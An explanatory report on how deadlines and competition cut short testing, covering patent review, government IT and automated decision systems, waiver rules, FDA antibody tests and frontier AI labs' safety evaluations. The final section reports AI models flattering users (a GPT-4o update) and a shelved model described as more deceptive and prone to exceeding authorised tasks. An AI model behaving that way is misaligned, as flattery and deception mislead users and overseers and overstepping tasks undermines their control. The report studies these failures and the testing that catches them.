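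The Justice Department is allowed to carry unspent IT money into the following year, so it doesn't have to rush to spend it before the deadline. It commits only 3.4% of its IT spending in the last week of the year, compared with 9.3% of its other contract spending, and its last-week IT projects showed no drop in ratings. This suggests that removing the deadline pressure prevents the drop, though the department had few such contracts.

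The study doesn't show that agencies did less software testing, since they sign the first contract long before a system is ready to test. Agencies may also have spent leftover money on projects they didn't much need. But an unneeded project can still finish on time and within budget, so the low ratings suggest hurried preparation was at least part of the problem.

### Patent examiners with less time

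American patent examiners get a set number of hours to review each application, 19 on average, and each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts that time by 10% to 15%. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed the same examiners through these cuts.

The study's design removes several common doubts. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners don't get easier cases. Examiners take different numbers of years to reach a given grade, which separates the effect of promotion from that of experience. Some promotions and pay rises leave the hours unchanged, which helps separate the effect of time from that of promotion. The study covers more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012, so a few disputed cases could not overturn the result.

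As patent examiners rose from a junior grade to a senior one, their time per application fell by about half, and the share they granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Frakes and Wasserman put the relative increase at 15% to 28%, which implies a starting grant rate of about 67%. At that rate, refusals would fall from 33 in 100 applications to between 14 and 23. Examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most work to justify.

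Patents granted after the time-reducing promotions were less likely to succeed at the European and Japanese offices, which apply similar rules and spend more on each application. This is fairly good evidence that the extra patents were weaker, rather than sound ones that junior examiners would have been too strict to grant.

The examiners erred towards approval partly because the law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who can't find a reason to refuse it must grant it. A fixed launch date has a similar effect on an automated decision system, because the launch goes ahead unless a tester finds a serious fault in time. If the system must pass testing before launch, a shortage of time delays the launch instead, as it did when Nevada held back its appeals tool because it wasn't accurate enough.

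### Cost-cutting, governance, vendors and expertise

In the patent study, examiners became less thorough as they became more senior, which is the best evidence that a lack of expertise doesn't explain weak scrutiny. In many public bodies, though, expertise may matter more than time. The University of Michigan had researchers who could test Epic's models, but a small hospital without a statistician might learn little from another six months of testing.

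Comparisons within one agency also make weak governance an unlikely explanation for the drug and contract results, since the FDA's managers were no worse in December than in October. Poor governance can still do the same damage without a deadline, as in HMRC's rollout, where staff moved a key check and nobody formally assessed the risk. Governance may also determine how much harm a deadline does, because a firm pass mark gives an agency a standard to keep to as the date approaches.

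Cost-cutting is harder to separate from urgency. In the patent office, lack of time and lack of money are nearly the same thing, because giving examiners twice as long per application would mean hiring about twice as many or letting the queue grow. The patent study therefore measures the effect of workload and is most relevant to backlogs. The drug and contract studies come closer to measuring the effect of a deadline, because an agency has much the same staff just before one as just after.

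None of these studies isolates the effect of vendor incentives. Epic could sell its sepsis model without an independent test, and a hospital that wanted one had to run it itself. Deadlines may also strengthen a vendor's position. Liebman and Mahoney cite a Defense Department employee who recalled contractors camping outside contracting offices on 30 September in case money came through. An official who must commit funds by midnight has no time to require a trial first, so vendor incentives and a deadline can both reduce testing in the same purchase.

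The evidence that time pressure reduces scrutiny is strong for patents, moderate for IT contracts and contested for drug deadlines. The effects are also modest compared with the worst failures of automated systems. Halving an examiner's time changed the outcome of fewer than one application in five, whereas MiDAS was wrong about more than nine people in ten. A deadline could make testing less thorough, but it doesn't by itself explain why an agency would accuse thousands of people of fraud without checking whether the accusations were true.

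### A study that would do better

No study has yet made this kind of comparison for automated decision systems. Such a study would have to start with a register that lists every system when an agency approves the project, including those the agency drops before launch. For each system, the agency would record the planned tests, the pass mark and the launch date, then note which tests it had completed by launch.

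Researchers would also need deadlines that vary for reasons unrelated to the systems. Late budgets might provide that variation. Congress finished its annual spending bills late every year from 2000 to 2009, by about ten weeks on average. Liebman and Mahoney found that a delay of that length pushes more contract spending into the last week of the year. If agencies dropped more tests in years when the money came later, the difficulty of particular projects would be unlikely to explain it. Where no law fixes the launch date, a government could also randomly choose half its projects to get eight extra weeks.

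An independent team would measure the results by running the same tests on a random sample of launched systems, without knowing which ones had been rushed. This would find faults in systems that never made the news and keep the team from looking harder at the rushed ones.

The study would have to be large. If 30% of unhurried projects and 45% of rushed ones skip at least one planned test, detecting that difference four times out of five would take about 160 projects in each group. Many of the 433 AI systems in the Dutch audit were only experiments, so several countries might have to pool their registers.

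Agencies could also skew the comparison between planned and completed tests by planning fewer tests. A team that expects a tight deadline may write a short list and complete every test on it, which would look like perfect compliance. An outside body would therefore have to set the minimum list for each type of system before anyone knew the launch date.

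## When urgency justifies less testing, and the rules that allow it

If time pressure weakens testing, that may still be acceptable. An office with thousands of unpaid claims could do more harm by testing new software for a year than by launching it with a minor fault. Supporters of an early launch usually argue that delay harms people, that the system would do better than the present process, and that staff can find and repair remaining faults once it is running.

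### The argument for launching sooner

Delay harms people who are waiting for money, treatment or a decision, but a deadline may protect only a budget saving, as Robodebt's did. Even where people are waiting, the old process usually carries on, so in a week's delay they lose only the improvement the new system would have brought. Lost savings can also hurt people, since the money could have paid for other services, but someone has to work out the amount, which may be modest. For example, waiting three months for experienced staff would have cost HMRC no more than about £7.5 million.

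The claim that the software beats the present process is harder to defend before a test, because the agency needs the test to find out. If the software is worse, each week of delay prevents harm. But the agency doesn't need certainty, and the present process may be poor enough, or the evidence from similar systems strong enough, to make an improvement likely. In Togo's rural programme, the phone model missed over half of the poorest people but still did better than choosing recipients by district.

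Repair after launch depends on somebody noticing the fault. People often don't know that software has treated them wrongly, and officials may not ask. The Home Office's inbox for problems with asylum summaries received seven reports in four months. Even after a fault is found, repair can be slow. Federal prisoners waited fifteen months for corrected PATTERN weights to come into use. Some harm can't be undone, such as two weeks spent in quarantine by mistake. Still, some faults appear only in live use, and an attentive team can catch them quickly. Canada's border agency found ArriveCAN's quarantine fault 16 days after release and fixed it six days later.

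Even if all three claims are true, launching sooner may be the wrong choice, because delay may do little harm and an early launch could do a lot. The people who gain from an early launch may also be different from those harmed by the system's faults. In the rebuilt American citizenship check, for example, nearly all the errors affected naturalised citizens. Supporters of an early launch can answer that waiting also harms people, even if nobody can identify them. To decide, the agency has to estimate both harms.

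### Weighing a test against the delay

Let q be the chance that a system has a serious flaw, and p the chance that a proposed test would find it. H is the harm the flaw would do each week, and L is the number of weeks it would run before somebody found and repaired it. Launching without the test leads to an expected harm of q × H × L, and the test would prevent a share p of that. If the test takes t weeks and each week of delay costs D, in the same units as H, testing is worthwhile if

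q × p × H × L > t × D

D is the expected benefit of a week's use, leaving out any harm from the serious flaw, which is already included in H. It should allow for the chance that the system is simply mediocre. Suppose new software for benefit claims has a 75% chance of leaving 900 fewer people waiting for payment in any week, and a 25% chance of leaving 300 more people waiting. If the unit is one person going without money for a week, D is 0.75 × 900 − 0.25 × 300, or 600.

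Suppose also that there is a 20% chance of a flaw that would wrongly stop payments to 2,000 people at a time and run for 20 weeks. A four-week test has a 50% chance of finding it. Testing prevents an expected 0.2 × 0.5 × 2,000 × 20, or 4,000, units of harm, while the delay causes 4 × 600, or 2,400, so the test is worth doing. If D were 1,200, the delay would cause 4,800 units of harm, and the test would do more harm than good.

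| Weeks the flaw would run | Harm the test prevents | Net gain if D = 600 | Net gain if D = 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8,000 | 5,600 | 3,200 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 1,600 | −800 |
| 12 | 2,400 | 0 | −2,400 |
| 5 | 1,000 | −1,400 | −3,800 |

How quickly an agency can detect and repair a flaw therefore matters as much as urgency. If the harm from delay doubles, the test is no longer worth running, unless the time the flaw would run also doubles. An agency that can find and repair a flaw within five weeks has a case for skipping this test even when delay does the lower amount of harm. One that would take 40 weeks should run the test even when delay does the higher amount. Officials who plead urgency usually talk about the harm from delay (D), and they should also have to produce evidence about how long a flaw would run (L).

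An agency can also run a test shorter than the full four weeks, and the first week usually finds the most. Suppose the chance of having found the flaw is 30% after one week, 42% after two, 47% after three and 50% after four. The first week prevents 2,400 units of harm, the second another 960, the third 400 and the fourth 240. If each week of delay causes 1,200 units of harm, the agency should test for one week and then launch. If each week causes 600, it should test for two weeks, for a net gain of 2,160 units, compared with 1,600 for the full four. In this example, urgency can justify a shorter test but not skipping the first week.

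Nobody knows q, the chance of a serious flaw, before testing, and people who want to launch will tend to guess low. It may help to work out the value of q at which testing breaks even, then judge whether the real chance is higher. In the example, the four-week test breaks even if q is 12% at the lower cost of delay and 24% at the higher one. A manager who can't say whether q is 10% or 15% may still be able to say whether it is above 24%, especially if the agency has kept records of its earlier launches.

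The formula adds up harm, but some harms can't be meaningfully added. It would count 2,000 people each losing one week's money as equal to one person losing 2,000 weeks' money, although the second is a catastrophe. It also assumes that the harm ends when the repair is made. If a wrong decision is irreversible, such as an eviction or a missed cancer, the harm continues however small L is, because a quick repair protects only future cases. H must therefore include the lasting effects.

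### Shadow running, staged rollout and expiry dates

An agency that can't wait for a full test can often limit the damage a flaw would do. Shadow running, in which the system runs but nobody acts on its output, removes nearly all of that damage. Each week of it delays the system's benefits as much as any other week of waiting, so it suits systems that could do a lot of harm each week. It causes the least delay if it starts before the system is urgently needed. The University of Michigan could test the Epic index on Covid-19 patients quickly because it was already running the index in the background. Shadow running can't show how staff or the public will respond to the output. The Medicaid grace period is a partial version, since states send real letters but remove nobody.

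A staged rollout multiplies H by the share of cases it covers, while the remaining people keep waiting. In the example where delay does more harm, a four-week test before launch produces a net loss of 800. Suppose the agency instead launches to half the cases for four weeks, and that watching those cases is as likely to reveal the flaw as the test would have been. The delay now does 2,400 units of harm, because only half the people are waiting. The expected harm from a flaw during the first stage is 0.2 × 1,000 × 4, or 800. The total is 3,200, against 4,000 units of harm prevented, so the staged launch produces a net gain of 800. Starting with a tenth of the cases would produce a net loss of 480, because nearly everyone would still be waiting.

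A staged rollout works only if the first stage lasts long enough for its results to arrive. HMRC expanded its Child Benefit checks before it had those results, then capped new enquiries when it relaunched the checks. The first cases must also resemble the later ones, because an agency that begins with its simplest claims will learn little about the complicated ones.

An expiry date limits L because permission to use the system lapses after, say, eight weeks unless the team presents evidence that it works. If that check would reveal the flaw, the expected harm of launching without a test falls from 8,000 units to 3,200. An expiry date also shifts the burden of proof from those who want to stop the system to those who want to keep it. But the agency may be unable to let the permission lapse if it has already dismissed the people who ran the old process, and renewals can become routine.

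All three methods rely on checking real decisions, which can take little work. If a flaw affects 5% of decisions and experienced staff check 50 random decisions a week, they have about a 92% chance of seeing at least one affected decision in the first week (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If the flaw affects only 1%, the chance is about 40% a week. Staff still have to recognise the mistake and report it to somebody who can stop the system.

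### Waivers in US civilian agencies

Several governments have rules that let officials use a system before it has met the ordinary requirements. In the United States, OMB's memorandum M-25-21 requires civilian agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment and to put other safeguards in place. An agency's chief AI officer may waive any of these requirements for a particular system after a written assessment of its risks. The officer must conclude either that meeting the requirement would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or that it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this decision.

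Urgency is not itself a ground for a waiver, but an impediment to critical operations is. A collapse in benefit payments would probably count as one, while a minister's promised launch date should not. But OMB leaves that judgement to an officer whose job includes promoting the use of AI. The agency must send OMB its reasons and evidence within 30 days of granting a waiver. It must also publish a summary, unless law or policy prevents it.

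The rules are weak on follow-up after a waiver is granted. The chief AI officer must certify each year that the waiver is still valid and reassess it if conditions change significantly. But the rules don't limit the number of renewals or require the agency to run the missing test later, so a waiver granted for a genuine emergency in 2026 could still be in force in 2030.

Other guidance leaves this rule unchanged. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report waivers. OPM's *Use of artificial intelligence in the federal hiring process*, from the government's personnel office, tells agencies with high-impact recruitment tools to apply the safeguards or ask their chief AI officer for a waiver. The National Archives, however, has set itself a stricter test. According to the National Law Review, it will grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances".

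Agencies have published very few waivers. They had until 3 April 2026 to bring high-impact systems into line with the requirements or stop using them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* surveyed 28 agencies and found that most did not mention waivers. The one waiver it describes let the Energy Department skip the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department classed that tool as not high-impact, so it may not have needed a waiver. Nothing in the published entry suggests that the tool was needed urgently.

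This could mean that agencies are doing the required tests, but an agency can also avoid them by deciding that a system isn't high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records management system, and the Energy Department did it with two tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant. These decisions may well be correct, since an office assistant seldom determines anyone's rights. But unlike a waiver, reclassifying needs no annual certificate, so an agency under pressure has a reason to prefer it.

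An agency can also miss the deadline. FedScoop found no updated inventory from the justice, health or homeland security departments, among others. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial tally of what agencies report, lists 445 high-impact systems out of 3,611. It found that on each safeguard about seven in ten agencies had stated nothing. A blank entry doesn't prove that nobody ran a test, but it makes the number of waivers a poor guide to how much testing agencies skip. More encouragingly, the Veterans Affairs department filled in the safeguard entries for 90 high-impact systems in use, and moved four others back to development or retired them.

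### Exceptions in the European Union and Canada

The European Union requires a conformity assessment before anyone sells or uses a high-risk AI system. The assessment checks whether the system meets legal standards for matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. *Article 46* of the EU AI Act allows an exception when there are exceptional reasons to protect public security, life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. A backlog of ambulance calls might qualify, unlike a backlog of tax returns.

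A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, decides whether to grant the exception. Under the American waiver, by contrast, the decision stays within the agency that wants the system. The authorisation lasts for a limited period while the assessment is carried out. The assessment must be finished "without undue delay", but the article sets no fixed deadline. The authority must also conclude that the system meets the substantive standards, so the exception mainly postpones the formal procedure. Police and civil protection bodies facing an imminent threat may start using the system first and request permission during or after use. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results.

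The exception has no practical use yet for most systems, because the assessment duty it excuses them from does not yet apply. The EU AI Act's *Article 46* and the main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force. Most of the high-risk duties now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to a law firm's summary, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Some other high-risk systems have until 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

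The postponement is a much broader exception than Article 46. It covers every stand-alone high-risk system for 16 months, and nobody has to show that a particular system is needed quickly or assess the risks of using it early.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases its requirements on a system's impact level, and a tight schedule doesn't lower that level. A department also can't avoid the rules by calling an early launch a pilot, as an American agency sometimes can. But strict rules don't ensure compliance. ArriveCAN's records lacked complete user-testing results for most of its major releases, and the team didn't need anyone's permission to leave them incomplete.

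### Speed and risk at the US defence department

M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems. The American defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, follows its own strategy, issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). In it, the Secretary of War told senior officials that military AI is a race in which "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend, but the strategy does not define the word.

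The strategy aims to put new commercial models in service within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying them. It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas in which officials must remove "blockers". A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The published text sets no expiry date for these waivers and does not require anyone to run the waived tests later.

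In terms of the formula, the Secretary has declared that t × D is greater than q × p × H × L for a whole department. That could be right for some projects. An army without a working defence against drones may lose soldiers every week. The strategy also calls for simulation and constant field trials, with feedback "within days not years", which would shorten L. But the same strategy covers a chatbot for three million staff and software agents for planning attacks. H is far larger for a mistake in choosing a target than for one in a travel request, so one answer is unlikely to fit both. The 30-day limit also fixes the length of the test before anyone has estimated the harm, unless the company supplies the model before its public release.

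The strategy requires monthly reports on how quickly projects deploy. It also requires data on how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions, but not a count of errors. Field trials will shorten L only if somebody checks for mistakes as well as use.

| Exception | Who decides | How long it lasts | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian waiver | The agency's chief AI officer | No limit, with yearly certification | No duty to run the missing test |
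| US civilian pilot | The agency's chief AI officer | "Limited" scale and duration | Full safeguards before wider use |
| EU Article 46 | A national market surveillance authority | A limited period | Completion of the assessment |
| US defence waiver | The Barrier Removal Board | Not stated | Not stated |

### Antibody tests sold without review

None of these exceptions has yet produced enough evidence to show whether it was wise to skip testing, but a policy on medical tests has. In March 2020 the FDA let companies sell Covid-19 antibody tests without reviewing them. Like automated decision systems, antibody tests sort people into groups and make mistakes, and independent laboratories later measured how many mistakes these tests made.

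Strict review did serious harm early in the COVID-19 pandemic. During an emergency the FDA can authorise a product on weaker evidence than usual, but by February 2020 it had authorised only one test for current infection, made by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). As the virus spread, many public health laboratories could not use that test for weeks, according to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the US health department's Office of Inspector General. On 29 February the FDA let qualified laboratories use their own diagnostic tests as soon as they had validated them, provided that they applied for authorisation within 15 business days.

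On 16 March the FDA went further for antibody tests, which detect a past infection. A company had to validate its own test, notify the agency, and include a statement that the FDA had not reviewed it, but it did not have to apply for authorisation. The FDA allowed this mainly because its reviewers were overloaded with diagnostic tests and because it expected researchers to use antibody tests to study the spread of the virus, where a wrong result would rarely affect a patient's care. It also intended to restrict unreviewed tests to laboratories certified for complex work.

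BioSpace's *Concerns Over Open-Door Policy for COVID-19 Tests Cited in New FDA Letter* reports that 37 commercial manufacturers had notified the FDA by the end of March, and 164 by the end of April. *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021) describes established firms selling tests alongside companies better known for scar lotion. Some sellers falsely claimed FDA approval. The FDA's website added to the confusion by listing the unreviewed products.

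The expected use changed too. On 31 March, 113 members of Congress urged the government to distribute antibody tests quickly so that people could prove they were immune and return to work. Nobody yet knew whether antibodies prevented reinfection. A false positive, which would have done little harm in a research survey, could now lead someone to stop taking precautions. The FDA had estimated H for research surveys and could not prevent people from using the tests to judge their own immunity.

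### How well the antibody tests worked

In the best-known failure, the city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on antibody tests, mistakenly believing they would help diagnose current infections. The manufacturer advertised a specificity of 97%, meaning that 97% of people without antibodies would test negative. West and colleagues put the true figure at close to 20%.

More systematic testing gave mixed results. *Evaluation of serological lateral flow assays for severe acute respiratory syndrome coronavirus-2* (Trombetta, Kandigian and colleagues, 2021) compared 20 rapid kits selected in April 2020, using blood from 56 people with confirmed infections and 56 people sampled before the pandemic. The staff reading the kits did not know which samples came from which group. When results for the two types of antibody were combined, the kits had fairly good specificity, between 92.6% and 100%. Sensitivity,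 the share of infected people who tested positive, ranged from 33.9% to 94.6%. The lowest figures partly reflect a strict scoring method, because even the weakest kit detected 73% when scored only on the longer-lasting type of antibody. The researchers had also picked kits with promising reported results, so the market as a whole may have been worse.

The government's own evaluations were less favourable. That spring, the National Cancer Institute (NCI) began evaluating antibody tests that were already on sale or whose makers were seeking authorisation. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, the FDA had found by early 2021 that two-thirds of the applications for NCI-evaluated tests lacked adequate performance data. The NCI did not choose a random sample, so this figure cannot be applied to all antibody tests.

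Even a decent antibody test gives misleading results when few people have been infected. Suppose 50 people in a town of 1,000 have had the virus. A test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the minimum the FDA later set, would detect 45 of them but also give false positives for about 48 of the other 950, so more than half of the positive results would be wrong. With a specificity of 20%, as in Laredo, there would be 760 false positives.

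The FDA also found design or validation problems in 82 (66%) of the 125 applications it later analysed for diagnostic tests that laboratories had developed themselves. The early launch of diagnostic tests is easier to defend, because the country had almost no other way to find out who was infectious, and laboratories at least had to submit their data within three weeks. The FDA also relaxed its evidence standards more carefully for some diagnostic tests. When patient samples were scarce, it accepted artificial ones made by adding virus material to human specimens. It then sent developers of genetic tests a common reference material so that users could compare the tests' performance. By May, patient samples were easier to get, and the FDA began recommending them again.

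### The reversal and what the officials concluded

The FDA reversed the antibody policy on 4 May, seven weeks after announcing it. It required commercial manufacturers to apply for authorisation, with their data, within 10 business days, and set minimum accuracy levels. On the same day, FDA officials Shah and Shuren (2020) defended the original decision in *Insight into FDA’s Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, writing that flexibility had been critical in mid-March and that the balance of risks and benefits had since shifted.

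The harm continued after seven weeks. By 1 February 2021 the FDA had removed 225 antibody tests from its website, sent 15 warning letters and put 88 firms on an import alert. Some of the removed tests may have been accurate, since the FDA also removed tests whose manufacturers had not applied for authorisation. But West and colleagues found that nobody recalled the tests already sold, so a laboratory could keep using a bad one. Authorisation would also have required companies to report performance problems to the FDA, but those selling unreviewed tests had no such duty. By dropping the review, the FDA therefore lengthened L as well as shortening t.

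Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's medical devices centre and had co-written the defence in May, changed his mind within a year. In February 2021, he and Timothy Stenzel, the agency's head of diagnostics, called the March policy "flawed" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They wrote that, knowing what they now knew, they would not have let companies sell antibody tests without authorisation, even within the limits they had set. They acknowledged that other factors may have encouraged the flood of products, but said their policy had allowed it. Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA’s Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021) reprints long excerpts from their article.

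The officials had the benefit of hindsight, but the FDA probably had a better option in March, which was to review a handful of promising tests first. Researchers measuring the spread of the virus needed a few reliable tests and had little use for 164 of unknown reliability. The FDA authorised its first antibody test on 1 April and had authorised 12 by the day of the reversal. Reviewing a handful first would have delayed the surveys by weeks at most, though it would have taken some reviewers away from diagnostic tests.

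Shuren and Stenzel's most useful recommendation was to build the capacity for independent testing before the next outbreak. The NCI checked each antibody test on a standard panel of 110 frozen samples, 30 with antibodies and 80 without. If a test gives no false positives on the 80, the rule of three gives a lower bound of about 96% for its specificity. A fault as bad as Laredo's would show up much sooner, since about eight of the first ten negative samples would test positive. Setting up the panel was the slow part. The procedures, staff and contracts could have been arranged in advance, but samples from a new disease could not.

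A benefits or immigration office could prepare in much the same way by keeping a few hundred closed cases whose answers experienced staff have verified, including plenty of difficult cases and cases from small groups. It could then test new software on them in a day or two, so it would have much less reason to waive the test. The office would have to update the cases when the law changed and keep them hidden from the companies whose software it was testing.

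MedTech Dive reports that the central recommendation from Congress's audit office was for the FDA to define when it will let people use unauthorised tests. In 2020 the agency had to decide this during the busiest months its reviewers had ever had.

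## What competition has done to safety testing at frontier AI labs

Frontier labs can always postpone a release, because no law obliges them to launch a model on a particular day and no queue of claimants grows while they wait. But a lab that waits can lose customers and investors to a rival that launches first. This competitive urgency was strong in 2026. Tech Brew described AI companies that summer as competing fiercely for increasingly cost-conscious customers while many of the companies prepared to go public. OpenAI and Anthropic released leading models within days of each other in early September, and again in November.

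### What the labs test and who decides

Before releasing a model, labs run three main kinds of test, which they report in a "system card" published at release. Capability tests measure whether the model could help someone do serious harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and "AI self-improvement", meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Safeguard tests measure whether the product refuses or blocks dangerous requests, including those from users who try to trick it. Alignment tests measure whether the model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users, for example when its search tool is broken.

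The labs' own staff do much of the testing, but outside groups also take part, including METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents; SecureBio, which tests for biological misuse; and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

The lab makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for severe risks, an internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can accept or reject the recommendation. The leaders who judge whether the evidence is good enough are therefore also responsible for the revenue lost by waiting.

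### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers only days to evaluate its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". Unlike in most of the public-sector cases, insiders described both the shorter testing and the reason for it, though anonymously.

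The number of days of testing is a poor measure of the evidence gathered, but the sources made two more specific complaints. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune models for some tests, training them further on specialist material to find out how much they could help a determined person. It had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini included such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. The testers also sometimes worked on a checkpoint, a version saved before training had finished, rather than the model OpenAI released.

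OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. If the checkpoints were nearly identical, testing them would have been almost as accurate as testing the final models. But automating other tests doesn't make up for leaving fine-tuning out of the testing, so the report is fairly good evidence that OpenAI had narrowed its testing as well as shortened it.

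Earlier launches fit the same pattern. Windows Central reports that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. A test lasting a few days would probably have missed them, although later testers could look for them straight away. For GPT-4o in 2024, a source said OpenAI "planned the launch after-party before knowing if it was safe to launch". In early 2025, METR received GPT-4.5 a week before release, again as an earlier checkpoint.

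### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began flattering users and encouraging their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had scored well in its standard tests and that users in a small live trial had liked it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and launched the update based on the scores.

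OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch. The account doesn't mention rivals, so the case is weak evidence about the effects of competition. The schedule mattered less than the missing test and the decision to discount the testers' doubts, because running the same tests for longer would have produced the same good scores.

### Late and missing system cards

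Other labs released models without publishing their evidence first. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and its model card, the equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card six weeks later, in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model.

When a card is late, customers and outside researchers can't check the evidence until people are already using the model. The delay doesn't prove that the tests were late or short, since a lab may finish testing and then take weeks to write up the results. Even a card published at launch gives outsiders no time to object beforehand. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews the cards in detail, published *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) two and four days after the respective releases.

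California and the European Union now have rules for the developers of the most capable models, and OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit these rules. OpenAI and Anthropic also report longer and better documented outside tests than they did in 2025. But some gaps remained in 2026. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover the Pro version.

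### Promises that depend on rivals

Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that in April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, would announce the adjustment publicly, and would keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". The same revision stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, so the framework covered fewer harms.

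The clause is reasonable in that withholding a dangerous capability from OpenAI's customers may protect nobody if it is already freely available elsewhere. But the clause also lets the least careful lab influence the standard for the others. If every lab promised only to be somewhat stricter than its most reckless rival, one bad release could lower the standard everywhere without any lab breaking its promise. The clause alone doesn't show that OpenAI tested any model less, and the changes OpenAI announced in August 2026 made its requirements stricter.

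Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever other labs did. That commitment had been part of its original safety policy, from 2023. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that critics cited its decision to drop such unilateral commitments. The original promise was valuable because it did not depend on rivals, though the usual defence of dropping it, that a lab that stops alone hands the lead to less careful rivals, may be true.

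Both companies have therefore moved towards commitments that depend on what others do. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would work with other labs on shared standards, "with or without government support", and would advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Shared standards would reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting, but they offer no protection until the labs agree on them.

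### Releases that the labs held back

In 2026 the same two companies also delayed or restricted several models, although the commercial pressure had not eased.

| Date in 2026 | Decision or release |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 for general use |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows the release of GPT-6 Astra |
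| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some training |
| 3 September | OpenAI publishes the GPT-6 Astra system card |
| 28 September | Reuters reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because its hacking ability had leapt, and gave it to organisations that would use it to secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The restriction was a form of staged rollout, and about two months later Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that sent some risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic now routinely splits its releases into a public version and a restricted one. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable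 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

OpenAI's first delay came when its internal tests could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability, which OpenAI described as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI published the model's system card 27 days later, so the delay lasted only weeks.

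The later decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a test can stop a launch. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but instead released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the same month, OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

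GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so OpenAI lost the improvement rather than its whole product. It still gave up several weeks of advantage in a close race because of a bad test result. But the decision doesn't show how strict its standard was, because a company can reject one plainly unsatisfactory model and still accept weak evidence for the next.

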